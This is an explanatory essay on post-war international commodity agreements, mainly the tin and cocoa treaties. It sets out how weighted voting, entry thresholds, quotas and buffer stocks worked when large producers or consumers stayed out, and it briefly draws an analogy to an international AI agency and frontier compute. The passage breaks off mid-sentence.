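# Large producers and consumers outside commodity agreements

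## How commodity agreements worked and who voted in them

An international commodity agreement is a treaty between countries that export a raw material and countries that import it. Its members try to manage trade in that material, usually by keeping its price within an agreed range. After the Second World War, governments made such treaties for wheat, sugar, tin, coffee, cocoa and natural rubber, and ran them through councils in which both exporters and importers had votes. *International Commodity Agreements* (1975), a U.S. International Trade Commission report for the US Senate, did not count the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) as a commodity agreement, because no consuming country takes part in it.

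### Why governments made these treaties

Before the war, most such schemes were pacts among producers, and many contributed to their own failure. In 1905, when Brazil grew more than 85 percent of the world's coffee, it began to restrict planting and store surplus beans. This raised the price, which encouraged planting elsewhere, and by 1940 Brazil's share had fallen to 55 percent, according to a history of these schemes in the World Bank's *Commodity Markets Outlook* (2025).

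Governments set out the post-war design for commodity agreements in the *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization*, drawn up in 1948. Under Article 62, they could agree to control trade in a commodity only after finding either a burdensome surplus that threatened serious hardship to producers, many of them small, or widespread unemployment in the industry. They also had to find that market forces would not correct the problem in time, typically because buyers would take little more of the commodity even if it became much cheaper.

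Bilder, a State Department lawyer who had led the drafting group at the 1962 United Nations coffee conference, described how coffee supply responds to prices in *The International Coffee Agreement* (1963). A coffee tree takes three to five years to bear and then bears for another 25 to 40. Most of the grower's costs lie in buying and clearing land and planting trees, so he will generally pick the crop whatever the price. Supply therefore cannot rise quickly in a shortage, and trees planted during the shortage go on bearing long after it ends. More than twelve countries depended on coffee for 30 to 80 percent of their foreign exchange, and Bilder estimated that a one-cent fall in the price cost Latin America about $45 million a year.

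The Charter never came into force. Its chapter on commodities survived as an informal code of conduct, which guided the study group that prepared the first tin agreement, as Mallory recounts in *Conduct Unbecoming* (1990).

A second purpose grew in importance after 1964, when the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) began its work. Developing countries wanted a "New International Economic Order". A law journal note, *The Failure of International Commodity Agreements*, describes the extensive use of commodity agreements as part of that plan, intended to bring poorer countries further into world markets and raise living standards there. The tin treaties reflect this change. Mallory identifies three chief aims in the first, which governments signed in 1954: preventing unemployment, preventing excessive swings in price, and securing adequate supplies at reasonable prices.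 By 1981, the stated objectives of the *International Tin Agreement (Sixth)* included raising export earnings from tin, especially those of developing producers, to give them resources for faster growth.

Steadying a price can benefit both producers and consumers, whereas raising it moves income from consumers to producers. The U.S. International Trade Commission cited an official American estimate that the coffee agreement had transferred an average of $314 million a year from the United States to producing countries between 1964 and 1967. The United States accepted that cost partly because it wanted economic and political stability in Central America. Other importers, or the United States in another commodity market, could decide that the cost was too high.

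UNCTAD adopted an Integrated Programme for Commodities in 1976 to cover many more raw materials. A later article, also titled *International Commodity Agreements*, counted only four agreements concluded under the programme, for sugar, cocoa, tin and rubber, and only the rubber agreement was new.

| Commodity | First lasting post-war agreement | Main tools | End of price controls |
|---|---|---|---|
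| Wheat | 1949 | Purchase and sale contracts | 1971 |
| Sugar | 1953 | Export quotas, national stocks | 1984 |
| Tin | 1954 (in force 1956) | Buffer stock, export quotas | 1985 |
| Coffee | 1962 | Export quotas | 1989 |
| Cocoa | 1972 | Buffer stock, export quotas | 1993 |
| Natural rubber | 1979 | Buffer stock | 1999 |

The dates follow the World Bank's history and do not show the years when a sugar or coffee treaty existed but its quotas did not operate. Several of the organisations continued after their price controls ended, and they still collect statistics and give exporters and importers a place to meet. UNCTAD lists the rubber agreement, which ended in October 1999, as the last with any mechanism for regulating prices.

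### Export quotas and buffer stocks

An export quota is a limit on how much a member may export in a given period. Suppose three countries export all of the world's supply of some metal, shipping 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 tonnes a year at $1,000 a tonne. In a recession, buyers want only 90,000 tonnes at that price. If the exporters keep shipping 100,000 tonnes, the price must fall, say to $700, before buyers will take the last 10,000. The exporters' joint income then drops from $100 million to $70 million. If each instead ships a tenth less, the price holds at $1,000 and they earn $90 million between them.

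The same figures show the weakness of quotas. At $1,000 a tonne, each exporter would gain by quietly shipping a little more than its quota, as long as the other two kept to theirs. Importing members could help to stop this. Under the 1962 coffee agreement, every shipment from a member had to carry a certificate of origin, and importing members agreed to refuse other members' coffee that came without one. The U.S. International Trade Commission also objected that quotas tend to reward inefficient producers and penalise efficient ones, and that reallocating quotas between countries had proved extremely difficult.

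A buffer stock is a reserve of a commodity and cash. Its manager buys the commodity when prices are low and sells it when they are high. The floor price is the lowest price that the members undertake to defend, and the ceiling is the highest. For example, a manager might have $9 million to defend a floor of $900 a tonne and a ceiling of $1,170. In a year of glut, he has to spend $5.4 million on 6,000 tonnes to stop the price from falling below the floor. When a shortage later lifts the price to $1,170, he sells the 6,000 tonnes for about $7 million, which restrains the rise and makes a profit before storage and interest. But $9 million buys only 10,000 tonnes at the floor price, so if the surplus is 20,000 tonnes, the manager runs out of money halfway through and the price falls below the floor.

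In practice, agreements restricted these operations. Under the Sixth Tin Agreement, the ceiling price was 30 percent above the floor price, and the range between them was divided into equal thirds. At or below the floor, the manager had to offer to buy tin for as long as he had funds, unless the council instructed him otherwise. In the lowest third, he could buy to slow a fall in the price. In the middle third, he could trade only with special authority from the council. In the upper third, he could sell to slow a rise, and at the ceiling he had to offer whatever tin he held. The treaty provided for a normal stock of 30,000 tonnes, financed by member governments, and an additional 20,000 tonnes financed by borrowing.

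The tin agreements combined the two tools. When the price fell towards the floor, the council could impose export quotas so that the manager did not have to buy the whole surplus. For a long time this seemed to work. From 1956 to 1975, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission, the price dropped below the floor only briefly, in September 1958, and quotas were in force for less than five of those 19 years. The ceiling was much harder to hold, and the price rose above it in 1961, from 1963 to 1966, and again in 1973 and 1974. A manager who has sold all his tin cannot restrain a rise. Quotas made this worse because they reduced the purchases that would have built up his stock.

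Wheat had a different arrangement, the multilateral contract. Importers promised to buy certain quantities at no less than a minimum price, and exporters promised to supply certain quantities at no more than a maximum. The market set the price between those limits.

### One thousand votes on each side

Exporters and importers had opposing interests in decisions about the floor price and when quotas began. Article 63 of the Havana Charter therefore gave the importing countries, as a group, as many votes as the exporting countries. The agreements usually did this by giving each side 1,000 votes. Mallory describes the tin council's two equal blocs as an expression of partnership between producer and consumer.

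Within each side the members held share-weighted votes, that is, votes in proportion to their share of the members' production, exports, imports or consumption. The Sixth Tin Agreement used production for one side and consumption for the other. Each producing member received five initial votes, which gave even the smallest some voice, and the members divided the remainder by their percentages of production. With *n* producing members, a country whose share of their combined production is *s* receives

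votes = 5 + (1,000 − 5*n*) × *s*

With six producers, a country that mined 40 percent of the members' tin would have 5 + 970 × 0.40 = 393 votes, and one that mined 2 percent would have 24. The formula for consumers was much the same but used each country's average consumption over the previous three years. No member could hold more than 450 votes. The council recalculated the percentages every year and whenever a country joined or left.

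Most decisions required a simple distributed majority, meaning a majority of the votes cast by producers and, separately, a majority of the votes cast by consumers. If producers supported a motion to raise the floor price by 900 votes to 100 and consumers opposed it by 600 to 400, the motion would fail despite having 1,300 of the 2,000 votes. Some decisions needed two thirds on each side, including appointing the council's chairman and allowing the buffer stock manager to trade in the middle of the price range.

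The cap of 450 votes meant that no country had a majority on its own side if all the members voted, but a large country could still block decisions. Two thirds of a side's 1,000 votes is 667, so a country with 334 votes could stop any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

Members also contributed money according to these shares. Each member paid one two-thousandth of the council's administrative budget for each vote it held. Producers and consumers each financed half of the normal buffer stock, and within each half a country paid according to its percentage of production or consumption. Earlier, under the first tin agreement, the producing countries had financed the whole stock, as Mallory notes. Consumers still had half of the votes over it.

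Most United Nations bodies give each country one vote, but commodity councils weighted votes to reflect what Bilder called "differences in national stakes". A country that depends on tin exports has more to lose from a bad decision than one that exports a few hundred tonnes, and a large importer would pay more of any rise in price. These stakes were also easy to measure, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note by the research organisation Forethought that relies on a 1980 article by Zamora for its history. Commodity bodies had narrow functions, and anyone could look up a country's exports or imports, whereas a body with a wide remit would first have to agree on what to count.

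Weighted voting also had a bargaining purpose, because powerful states join more readily when their votes match their weight. A price agreement needs these states more than most treaties do, since it works by changing the quantity that reaches the market. The drawback is that larger members can outvote smaller ones. Forethought lists a higher risk of exploitation for weaker states, and lower compliance, among the disadvantages of weighted voting. In the 1960s and 1970s, developing countries campaigned against it in other organisations, but some continued to support it in commodity agreements. Many were large exporters of a single crop or metal, so the weighting in those councils could work in their favour.

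The formula divides votes only among members, so the producers hold 1,000 votes whether they mine nearly all of the world's tin or half of it. A non-member, or outsider, has no votes, pays nothing into the buffer stock and has no quota, but its output still affects the price that the members are trying to defend. The members' share of world production or trade, called their coverage, was often well below 100 percent. The World Bank puts it at about 65 percent of world production on average across the post-war agreements, and at about 20 percent for wheat. Many countries eat much of the wheat they grow, so the production figure understates how large the wheat agreement was at its start. The U.S. International Trade Commission put the 1949 agreement's coverage at 60 percent of trade.

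An agreement can survive with an average of 65 percent if the remaining 35 percent belongs to many small producers who cannot easily expand. The risk is greater if much of the remainder belongs to one country with cheap reserves, or if the largest buyer has not joined. What happens to the votes, the money and the market when a country of that size stays out? An international AI agency would face the same question if non-members held much of the world's frontier compute, the large stocks of advanced chips that train and run the most capable AI models.

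Tin and cocoa are the main cases of large producers or consumers staying outside an agreement. Brazil, China and Bolivia produced tin outside the Sixth International Tin Agreement, whose council became insolvent in October 1985. The largest cocoa producer, Côte d'Ivoire, and the largest consumer, the United States, both refused to join the 1980 cocoa agreement.

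## How votes and entry conditions changed when a large country stayed out

When Côte d'Ivoire and the United States refused to join the 1980 cocoa agreement, the cocoa council still had 1,000 exporting votes and 1,000 importing votes. The remaining members took over the votes the two countries would have held, along with their share of the council's running costs. The treaty required countries with a minimum share of exports and imports to join before it took effect, so that it would not start with too little of the trade. In both cocoa and tin, governments put the agreement into effect without meeting the minimum.

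### The vote formula in the cocoa agreement

Article 10 of the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1980* (1981) gave exporting members 1,000 votes in total and importing members another 1,000. The exporting members shared 100 of their votes equally. The other 900 went to those shipping at least 10,000 tonnes of ordinary "bulk" cocoa a year, in proportion to their average exports over the previous four years. The importing members also shared 100 votes equally, and split their other 900 in proportion to their average imports over three years.

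No member could hold more than 300 votes. Any votes above that figure went to the other members on the same side, under the same rules. Whenever a country joined or left, the council had to redistribute the votes.

For one of the larger exporters, before the cap,

proportional votes = 900 × *s* / *m*

where *s* is its share of the exports of all the larger exporters, and *m* is the combined share of those that are members. If they all join, *m* is 1. If a country with a tenth of the exports stays out, *m* falls to 0.9 and everyone else's proportional votes rise by 11 percent. If countries with half of the exports stay out, the votes of the rest double. The total is 900 in every case.

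Annex D of the treaty lists nine larger exporters and their average exports from 1975/76 to 1978/79. The table applies the formula to those figures only as an illustration, because the council used later trade figures and its actual membership at the time.

| Exporter | Share of listed exports | Votes out of 900, all nine in | Without Côte d'Ivoire | With the five that joined at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
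| Ghana | 26.35% | 237 | 306 | 329 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 22.52% | 203 | – | – |
| Brazil | 19.93% | 179 | 232 | 249 |
| Nigeria | 16.87% | 152 | 196 | 211 |
| Cameroon | 8.02% | 72 | 93 | 100 |
| Dominican Republic | 2.35% | 21 | 27 | – |
| Malaysia | 1.71% | 15 | 20 | – |
| Togo | 1.36% | 12 | 16 | – |
| Mexico | 0.89% | 8 | 10 | 11 |

With all nine countries in the agreement, Ghana gets 26.35 percent of the 900 votes, or about 237. Without Côte d'Ivoire, the other eight account for 77.48 percent of the listed exports. Ghana's share rises to 26.35 divided by 77.48, or 34 percent, which gives it about 306 votes although it exports no more cocoa. This exceeds the cap even before Ghana receives its share of the 100 equal votes.

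The effect on importers' votes is almost the same, because the United States had 22.54 percent of the imports in Annex E, nearly the same share as Côte d'Ivoire had of exports. The United States would have held about 203 of the 900 proportional votes. Its absence raises West Germany from about 117 votes to 151 and the Netherlands from about 93 to 120.

Other countries besides these two also stayed out. If we count only the countries that had joined when the treaty took effect, West Germany's proportional votes rise further, to about 188. The European Economic Community (EEC), whose ten member countries all took part, gained the most. Under Article 4, the Community could cast its members' combined votes on matters within its competence, and the 300-vote cap did not limit that total. The ten would have held about 406 of the 900 proportional votes if every listed importer had joined, and about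 655 among the countries that actually did. As half of the 20 importing countries, they also had half of the equal votes, which brings their total to about 705 out of 1,000. The Community could therefore have decided the importing side's position alone whenever it voted as a bloc.

### Blocking power and budget shares

The cocoa council needed a "special vote" to revise the price range, appoint the buffer stock manager or extend the agreement. This required two thirds of the votes cast on each side and the support of at least half of the members present and voting. As in the tin council, 334 votes on one side were enough to block a motion if every member on that side voted.

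Suppose only the nine listed exporters join. Each receives 11 equal votes. In total, Ghana has about 248 votes and Cameroon about 83. Their combined 331 votes are just too few to block a decision that needs a special vote. If Côte d'Ivoire stays out, Ghana reaches the cap of 300 votes and Cameroon rises to about 109, including its share of the votes Ghana has to give up. Together they then have about 409 votes, enough to block any such decision.

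Fifteen cocoa-growing countries joined at the start, most of them small exporters with only their equal votes. Without the cap, Ghana would have had about 336 votes in that group, enough to block decisions alone.

A single large member could still block a motion if others abstained, because the council counted only the votes cast. If exporters cast 800 votes, for example, Ghana's 300 would be more than a third. Article 12 let the council overcome opposition from one country, but not from two, by voting again. If three or fewer exporters, or three or fewer importers, had defeated a motion, the council could hold a second vote within 48 hours. If two or fewer defeated it again, the council could hold a third vote within 24 hours. If only one exporter or one importer then blocked it, the motion passed.

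Under Article 27, once the buffer stock had bought more than 100,000 tonnes within 12 months, its buying and selling prices fell by 4 cents a pound unless a special vote decided otherwise. Importers with 334 votes could therefore block that vote and force the cut, even if every exporter opposed it.

Redistributing votes also allowed decisions to pass with the support of countries that accounted for less trade. If every listed country had belonged and votes had matched trade exactly, a two-thirds majority would have represented about 67 percent of both exports and imports. Among the countries that joined at the start, the same majority represented roughly 48 percent of listed exports and 41 percent of listed imports. The council's decisions were just as binding on its members, but they no longer covered as much of the market.

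There is a case for dividing votes only among the members, since they had to obey the council's decisions and pay for its work. Reserving votes for an absent country could have made decisions impossible if the council had counted the unused votes as opposition.

Members whose votes increased also paid more, because Article 23 divided the administrative budget by votes, as the tin treaty did. On a hypothetical budget of $2 million, each of the 2,000 votes would cost $1,000. In the example with nine exporters, Ghana's bill would rise from about $248,000 to $300,000 when Côte d'Ivoire stayed out. Without the United States, West Germany would pay $151,000 for its proportional votes instead of $117,000. The two absent countries would have held about a fifth of the votes, so the other members had to cover about a fifth of the budget in their place. A levy on cocoa financed the buffer stock separately.

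### Entry thresholds

An entry threshold is the share of trade that ratifying countries must account for before an agreement takes effect. Unlike the vote formula, it uses a total that includes the trade of countries that stay out. It protects the first governments to ratify, which might otherwise have to limit their exports or finance a buffer stock while their largest competitors remained free to sell.

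To enter into force definitively, the cocoa treaty required ratification or an equivalent step by at least five exporting countries with 80 percent of the exports in Annex D, and by importing countries with 70 percent of the imports in Annex E. Article 66 also allowed the treaty to enter into force provisionally with the same percentages, but governments could then count towards them by giving notice that they would apply the treaty while their approval procedures continued.

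The United Nations' *Sixth International Tin Agreement* (1982) could enter into force definitively with countries representing at least 80 percent of production and 80 percent of consumption, or provisionally with 65 percent of each.

| Side of the agreement | Definitive threshold | Provisional threshold | Share of countries taking part at the start | Largest listed country missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
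| Cocoa exporters | 80% | 80% | 72.1% | Côte d'Ivoire, 22.5% |
| Cocoa importers | 70% | 70% | 61.9% | United States, 22.5% |
| Tin producers | 80% | 65% | 79.0% | Bolivia, 15.6% |
| Tin consumers | 80% | 65% | 49.0% | United States, 26.9% |

Each share in the fourth column is the sum of the percentages listed in the treaty for the countries that took part at the start, including those that applied it provisionally. Only the tin producers reached a threshold for provisional entry into force.

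A threshold can also let one large country prevent a treaty from taking effect. Côte d'Ivoire had more than 20 percent of the listed cocoa exports, so the other exporters could not reach the required 80 percent even if they all joined. The United States could not block the treaty alone, because the other importers had 77.5 percent of the listed imports and needed only 70 percent. The importers fell short only because some smaller importers had not joined either.

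Both treaties could take effect even if governments missed the required percentages. In that case, the Secretary-General of the United Nations had to call a meeting of the governments that had ratified the treaty or agreed to apply it, and those governments could put it into force among themselves. Neither treaty set a minimum share of trade for this decision.

### How the cocoa agreement took effect

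The deadline for the cocoa agreement was 31 May 1981. On 9 June, the British trade minister Cecil Parkinson told Parliament that the agreement had not received enough support from exporting and importing countries to enter into force automatically (Hansard 1981).

The Dutch government's treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad (1981), records when each country acted. By 31 May, the exporters had reached 72 percent, but the importers were well short of the share they needed, at about 47 percent. West Germany, with 13 percent of the listed imports, did not give notice until 26 June. Finland, Hungary and Argentina also acted in June.

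Supporting governments met in Geneva on 29 and 30 June and decided to put the whole agreement into force provisionally on 1 August. Côte d'Ivoire and the United States did not attend. Both had refused the agreement in a dispute over prices, but for opposite reasons.

The EEC also hesitated. According to the French government's bill asking parliament to approve the treaty, the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'Accord international de 1980* (1982), the Community could not at first support the Geneva decision because some of its members had reservations. France worked to persuade them before 1 August. The EEC's support mattered because, without its countries, the importing members would have had only about 17 percent of the listed imports.

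France said the agreement covered 72 percent of exports and 61 percent of world imports, and expected it to work satisfactorily at that level. In the bill, the government presented the agreement as part of France's policy on relations between rich and poor countries, and as a response to 18 months of falling cocoa prices. The government had these other reasons to support the agreement, so its confidence is weak evidence that 72 percent was enough.

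The French figures match the treaty's tables, apart from a small rounding difference. But Annex D lists only the nine countries that exported at least 10,000 tonnes of bulk cocoa a year, so the 72 percent is a share of their exports and not quite a share of world exports.

Besides Côte d'Ivoire, the listed exporters missing when the agreement took effect were the Dominican Republic, Malaysia and Togo. These three together had 5.4 percent of the listed exports, less than a quarter of Côte d'Ivoire's share. After the United States, the larger importers that stayed out were Japan, Poland, Canada, Spain, Australia and Austria, with 10.9 percent between them. If Japan, Poland, Canada and Spain had joined, the importers would have passed 70 percent without the United States.

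In two earlier agreements, provisional entry had worked as a temporary arrangement that gave governments time to finish ratifying. The previous cocoa treaty, the United Nations' *International Cocoa Agreement, 1975*, entered into force provisionally in October 1976 and definitively in November 1978. The United Nations' *Fifth International Tin Agreement, 1975* entered into force provisionally in July 1976 and definitively in June 1977.

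In 1981, more time could not have helped the agreement meet its entry conditions unless Côte d'Ivoire decided to join. The entry-into-force record in the United Nations' *Accord international de 1980 sur le cacao* gives a provisional date but no definitive one. The council extended the agreement twice, and it expired in September 1986.

The treaty also did not provide for another coverage test if a member left. Any member could withdraw on 90 days' notice, and the agreement did not have to end if coverage fell below a certain level.

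### How the tin agreement took effect

A year later, the Sixth Tin Agreement was missing a larger share of consumption. The United States and the Soviet Union had both belonged to the fifth agreement but decided not to join the sixth, according to the British Department of Industry's *Briefing for the House of Commons Select Committee on Industry and Trade* (1982). The United States was the world's largest tin consumer. The two countries together accounted for 36 percent of consumption in the treaty's list, which left the other listed consumers with 64 percent, one percentage point short of the threshold for provisional entry.

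Governments met in Geneva in June 1982 and got around the threshold the same way the cocoa countries had. The United Nations' one-page *Decision* (1982) putting the agreement into force is dated 23 June. By then, consuming countries with only about 30 percent of listed consumption had ratified or given notice. Japan and India did so on 28 June, raising the figure to 49 percent by the time the agreement began on 1 July.

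Of the nine producers listed in the treaty, four took part at the start: Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Australia. Bolivia was the largest producer absent, and Brazil, Nigeria, Rwanda and Zaire were also missing.

The tin vote formula differed from the cocoa formula but had the same effect. Malaysia would have had about 341 votes if all nine listed producers had joined, and about 441 with the four that took part at the start, just below the tin council's cap of 450. It could have blocked a two-thirds majority in either case, and it still had a blocking vote during the council's crisis in 1985. Japan's position changed more. It would have had roughly 150 votes if every listed consumer had joined, but about 328 among those that did, a few short of the third needed to block a decision.

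In tin, members' contributions were less closely tied to their votes. If the consuming members had divided their half of the normal buffer stock in the same way as the votes, Japan's share of it would have risen from 17.2 percent to 35.1 percent. While the agreement was provisional, Article 22 prevented this by limiting each member's contribution to 125 percent of what it would have owed if every listed country had joined. The consuming members accounted for 49 percent of listed consumption and held all 1,000 consumer votes, but under this limit they owed at most about 61 percent of their half, or the value of 9,200 tonnes instead of 15,000.

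Even this overstated the money available at first. Under Article 53, a government applying the treaty provisionally could give notice that its own legal procedures prevented it from paying into the buffer stock. It then had no vote on prices, export controls or the stock, and this arrangement could last only 12 months unless the council extended it. The United Nations list of participants shows that several countries, including West Germany and Canada, made no contribution on these terms. Those two countries accounted for more than a fifth of the tin used by participating consumers.

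The thresholds also depended on which countries were listed. Neither of the tin treaty's lists included China, although the Department of Industry ranked it as the fifth-largest consumer. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand had 73 percent of production in the producers' list, but the department's estimates put their share of world mine production at about 54 percent. Different years may explain part of the gap, but leaving producers out of the list also made the members' share of world production look larger than it was.

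The treaty also fixed the producers' percentages at their 1980 levels. Brazil's, which was based on its net exports, was only 1.23, so Brazil's absence made almost no difference to the entry test. The percentages did not reflect whether a country's output was about to grow or decline.

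## Why supply from outside weakens quotas and price floors

When output grows outside an agreement, the members can hold the price only by selling less or storing the surplus. How much they must withhold depends on how much buyers cut their purchases at the higher price and how much outside producers raise their output.

### Residual demand

Residual demand is the part of world demand left for members to supply after outsiders have sold their output. If the world buys 100,000 tonnes of a metal a year at $1,000 a tonne, and outsiders supply 26,000 tonnes, residual demand at that price is 74,000 tonnes.

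A higher price reduces the amount members can sell, because buyers want less metal and outsiders sell more. The elasticity of demand or supply is the percentage by which its quantity changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Let *e* be the elasticity of world demand (ignoring its minus sign), *n* the elasticity of outside supply, and *s* the members' share of world supply.

If the price rises by 1 percent, world purchases fall by *e* percent. Outsiders, who supply the remaining share of 1 − *s*, raise their output by *n* percent. The members must make room for both changes, so they have to cut *e* + (1 − *s*)*n* percent of world supply. Dividing by *s* expresses that cut as a percentage of their own output:

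elasticity of residual demand = (*e* + (1 − *s*)*n*) / *s*

If the members supply the whole market, *s* is 1 and the answer is *e*. As their share falls, they have more outside output to offset and less of their own to cut.

The table shows what happens when members raise the price from $1,000 to $1,100. It compares market shares of 74 percent and 52 percent because the tin council's coverage fell from the first to the second. The values used for *e* (0.3) and *n* (0.5) are illustrative, not estimates for tin or cocoa. With these values, the elasticity of residual demand is about 0.58 at a 74 percent share and 1.04 at a 52 percent share.

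| | Members supply 74% | Members supply 52% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in world purchases | 3,000 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes |
| Extra output from outsiders | 1,300 tonnes | 2,400 tonnes |
| Cut the members must make | 4,300 tonnes (5.8%) | 5,400 tonnes (10.4%) |
| Members' revenue | $74.0m → $76.7m | $52.0m → $51.3m |
| Outsiders' revenue | $26.0m → $30.0m | $48.0m → $55.4m |

In the second case, the members cut their output by a larger percentage than the price rises, so their revenue falls. With these elasticities, the turning point is a share of about 53 percent. The same arithmetic applies if the members try to prevent a 10 percent fall in price rather than raise the price.

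Revenue can fall without profit falling. The members with 52 percent lose about $740,000 in sales but mine 5,400 fewer tonnes, so their profit rises if each of those tonnes would have cost more than $137 to produce. But the tin treaties aimed to protect employment and, later, to raise export earnings, and a cut that increases the mining companies' profits can still fail to do either.

### The short run and the long run

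In the first months after a price rise, outsiders can sell only what their existing mines or trees produce, plus any stocks they hold. Given several years, they can open new mines or harvest new trees. Buyers also need time to switch to other materials. Larger elasticities for longer periods can account for these delays in the formula. The values in this table are again illustrative.

| Time allowed | *e* | *n* | Elasticity with a 74% share | Elasticity with a 52% share |
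|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| Long | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.16 | 2.08 |

Restricting output raises revenue in the short run even for members with only 52 percent of the market, but lowers it in the long run even for members with 74 percent. A council's policy could therefore succeed for several years while the high price financed the mines that would later weaken it. Brazil's coffee restrictions before the war similarly led to more planting elsewhere.

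Rogers (1990) explains in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* that how quickly tin miners respond to prices depends on the type of mine. Gravel pump mines, which wash ore out of loose deposits, cost little to close and reopen, so their output follows the price closely. But Bolivia and Indonesia kept mines open even at very low prices because they needed the jobs and foreign exchange. A price surge in 1989 brought enough extra tin onto the market to undo much of the work of the Association of Tin Producing Countries (ATPC), a producers-only body that ran export quotas after the tin council failed. Total stocks rose from 33,200 to 43,200 tonnes during the quota period that ended in February 1990.

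Demand for tin seems to have responded slowly to price changes. Rogers cites evidence that high prices in the 1970s encouraged manufacturers to use less tin or replace it. In six large industrial countries, tinplate's share of tin consumption fell from 39 percent in 1976 to 28 percent in 1986, although slower industrial growth also held down demand for tin in some countries. The price collapsed in 1985, but Rogers found little sign that cheaper tin had attracted new customers by 1990. High prices may therefore have driven away some buyers who did not soon return.

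Rogers also gives a reason to doubt that price support always attracts new mines. He argues that export controls discouraged investment and made it hard for new producers to enter the market, so high-cost mines in Bolivia and elsewhere survived at the expense of cheaper ones. This argument applies better to member countries, where a company had little reason to open a mine if a quota would prevent it from exporting the metal. A company outside the agreement faced no such limit, and its main risk was that the price floor would collapse before the mine had paid for itself.

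### Why the buffer stock must keep buying

Suppose the members of a tin agreement supply 74,000 tonnes a year and outsiders 26,000, and the market is in balance at a floor price of $1,000 a tonne. Outside output then grows by 3,000 tonnes a year, while demand and the members' exports stay the same. To hold the floor, the buffer stock manager must buy 3,000 tonnes in the first year, 6,000 in the second, 9,000 in the third and 12,000 in the fourth. By then he has spent $30 million on 30,000 tonnes, as much as the entire normal stock under the Sixth Tin Agreement. Even if outside output then stops growing, he must buy another 12,000 tonnes every year. No shortage develops that would let him sell the tin, because the floor price keeps the new outside mines profitable.

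The members could instead cut their exports by 12,000 tonnes. This would reduce their sales by 16 percent, from $74 million to $62 million, and their market share to 62 percent, without raising the price. With *e* at 0.3 and *n* at 0.5, the elasticity of residual demand would rise from 0.58 to 0.79, making any further price increase more expensive for them.

The tin council had to use both quotas and a price floor. Between 1978 and 1983, world production of tin metal exceeded consumption by about 110,000 tonnes despite export controls, according to Rogers. Mallory found that by early 1985 members had kept their exports almost 40 percent lower for three years, while non-members and smugglers increased theirs. In 1984, smugglers in Southeast Asia put roughly 14,000 tonnes on the market, about a tenth of world exports. Smuggled tin came from member countries, but it affected the price as outside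 supply did because no quota limited it.

The surplus came from a deep world recession as well as from outside supply. In 1981 consumption fell to 85 percent of production. Smaller cuts would have been enough if outside producers had not been expanding at the same time.

The buffer stock manager bought 51,665 tonnes of tin in 1982, 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984. The low figures for 1983 and 1984 understate the support the price needed, because the manager was also trading heavily in contracts for future delivery. In some of these deals, a metal dealer bought tin and kept it off the market for the council, which paid interest and commission. The tin still belonged to the dealer, so it did not count towards the limit on the council's stock.

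Rogers points out that misjudging a downward price trend is much more expensive than misjudging an upward one. If the trend is upward and the council raises its price range too slowly, the manager sells all his tin and the price rises above the ceiling, but he is left with cash, usually at a profit. If the trend is downward and the council lowers the range too slowly, he is left with a full warehouse and no cash. Lowering the floor then does not restore his ability to buy, and he loses money on any tin he sells. Export controls are his only remaining defence. Growing outside supply pushes the trend downward, so it exposes the council to the more expensive mistake.

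Borrowing can postpone the collapse of a price floor. Banks lent the tin council 70 to 75 percent of the value of its metal, and its manager used the loans to buy more tin, against which he could borrow again. At 75 percent, $10 million of tin would support a loan of $7.5 million, then another of $5.6 million, and so on towards a total of $30 million in loans. But the council owed interest on everything it borrowed, and any fall in the price would reduce the value of the tin securing the loans.

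### Why a producer might stay out

An outsider sells at the supported price without restricting its output, which economists call free-riding. In the example of a 10 percent price rise, outsiders' revenue increases by about 15.5 percent in both cases. Members' revenue rises by 3.6 percent in one case and falls by 1.4 percent in the other, although their restraint raised the price.

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, analysed the problem for an industry of identical firms. Some form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit, given the residual demand they face. The rest take that price as given and produce as much as is profitable for them.

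In this model, an outsider always earns more than a member. If it produced as much as a member, it would make the same profit, but another tonne would still cost less to produce than it sells for, so the outsider profits by producing more. Each member's profit also rises as the cartel grows, so members always want more firms to join. The paper quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

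A cartel can still survive. When a firm leaves, the cartel restricts output less and the price drops, so a firm thinking of leaving must compare its present profit with what it would earn at the lower price. The paper calls a cartel internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. An agreement that meets both conditions is self-enforcing, because no member has to be compelled to stay.

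With a finite number of firms, at least one cartel is always stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. One can be found by starting with a single firm and adding others for as long as the next one gains by joining. If there are countless tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because a firm can leave without noticeably affecting the price, and so without penalty.

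The stable cartel may be very small. In the paper's worked example, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms. The table applies the example's demand and cost functions to an industry of ten firms, with the price and profit under free competition both set at 100.

| Firms in the cartel | Price | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |
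| 2 | 101.0 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 9 | 125.4 | 125.4 | 157.2 |
| 10 | 133.3 | 133.3 | – |

If all ten firms join the cartel, each earns 133.3, but a firm that leaves while the other nine stay earns 157.2. In a cartel of four, a member earns 104.2 and could earn 104.7 by leaving. In a cartel of three, a member earns 102.3 and would earn only 102.0 outside, so it stays. But a cartel of three raises the price by only 2.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for a cartel of all ten.

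Kamijo and Nakanishi showed that relatively large cartels can last if firms look ahead and the cartel adjusts its price to influence outsiders' decisions. A firm that looks ahead would consider, for example, whether others would follow it out of the cartel. It is hard for a commodity agreement to adjust its price this way, because its floor price changes only by a vote of exporters and importers.

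### Cheating members and outside competitors

Osborne (1976), in *Cartel problems*, set out five difficulties that any cartel must overcome. Chambers and Woolverton (1979), in *Why Not A Wheat Cartel?*, used them to test a plan for American grain companies and the Canadian and Australian wheat boards to sell abroad jointly. One difficulty is competition from outside. The other four arise among the members:
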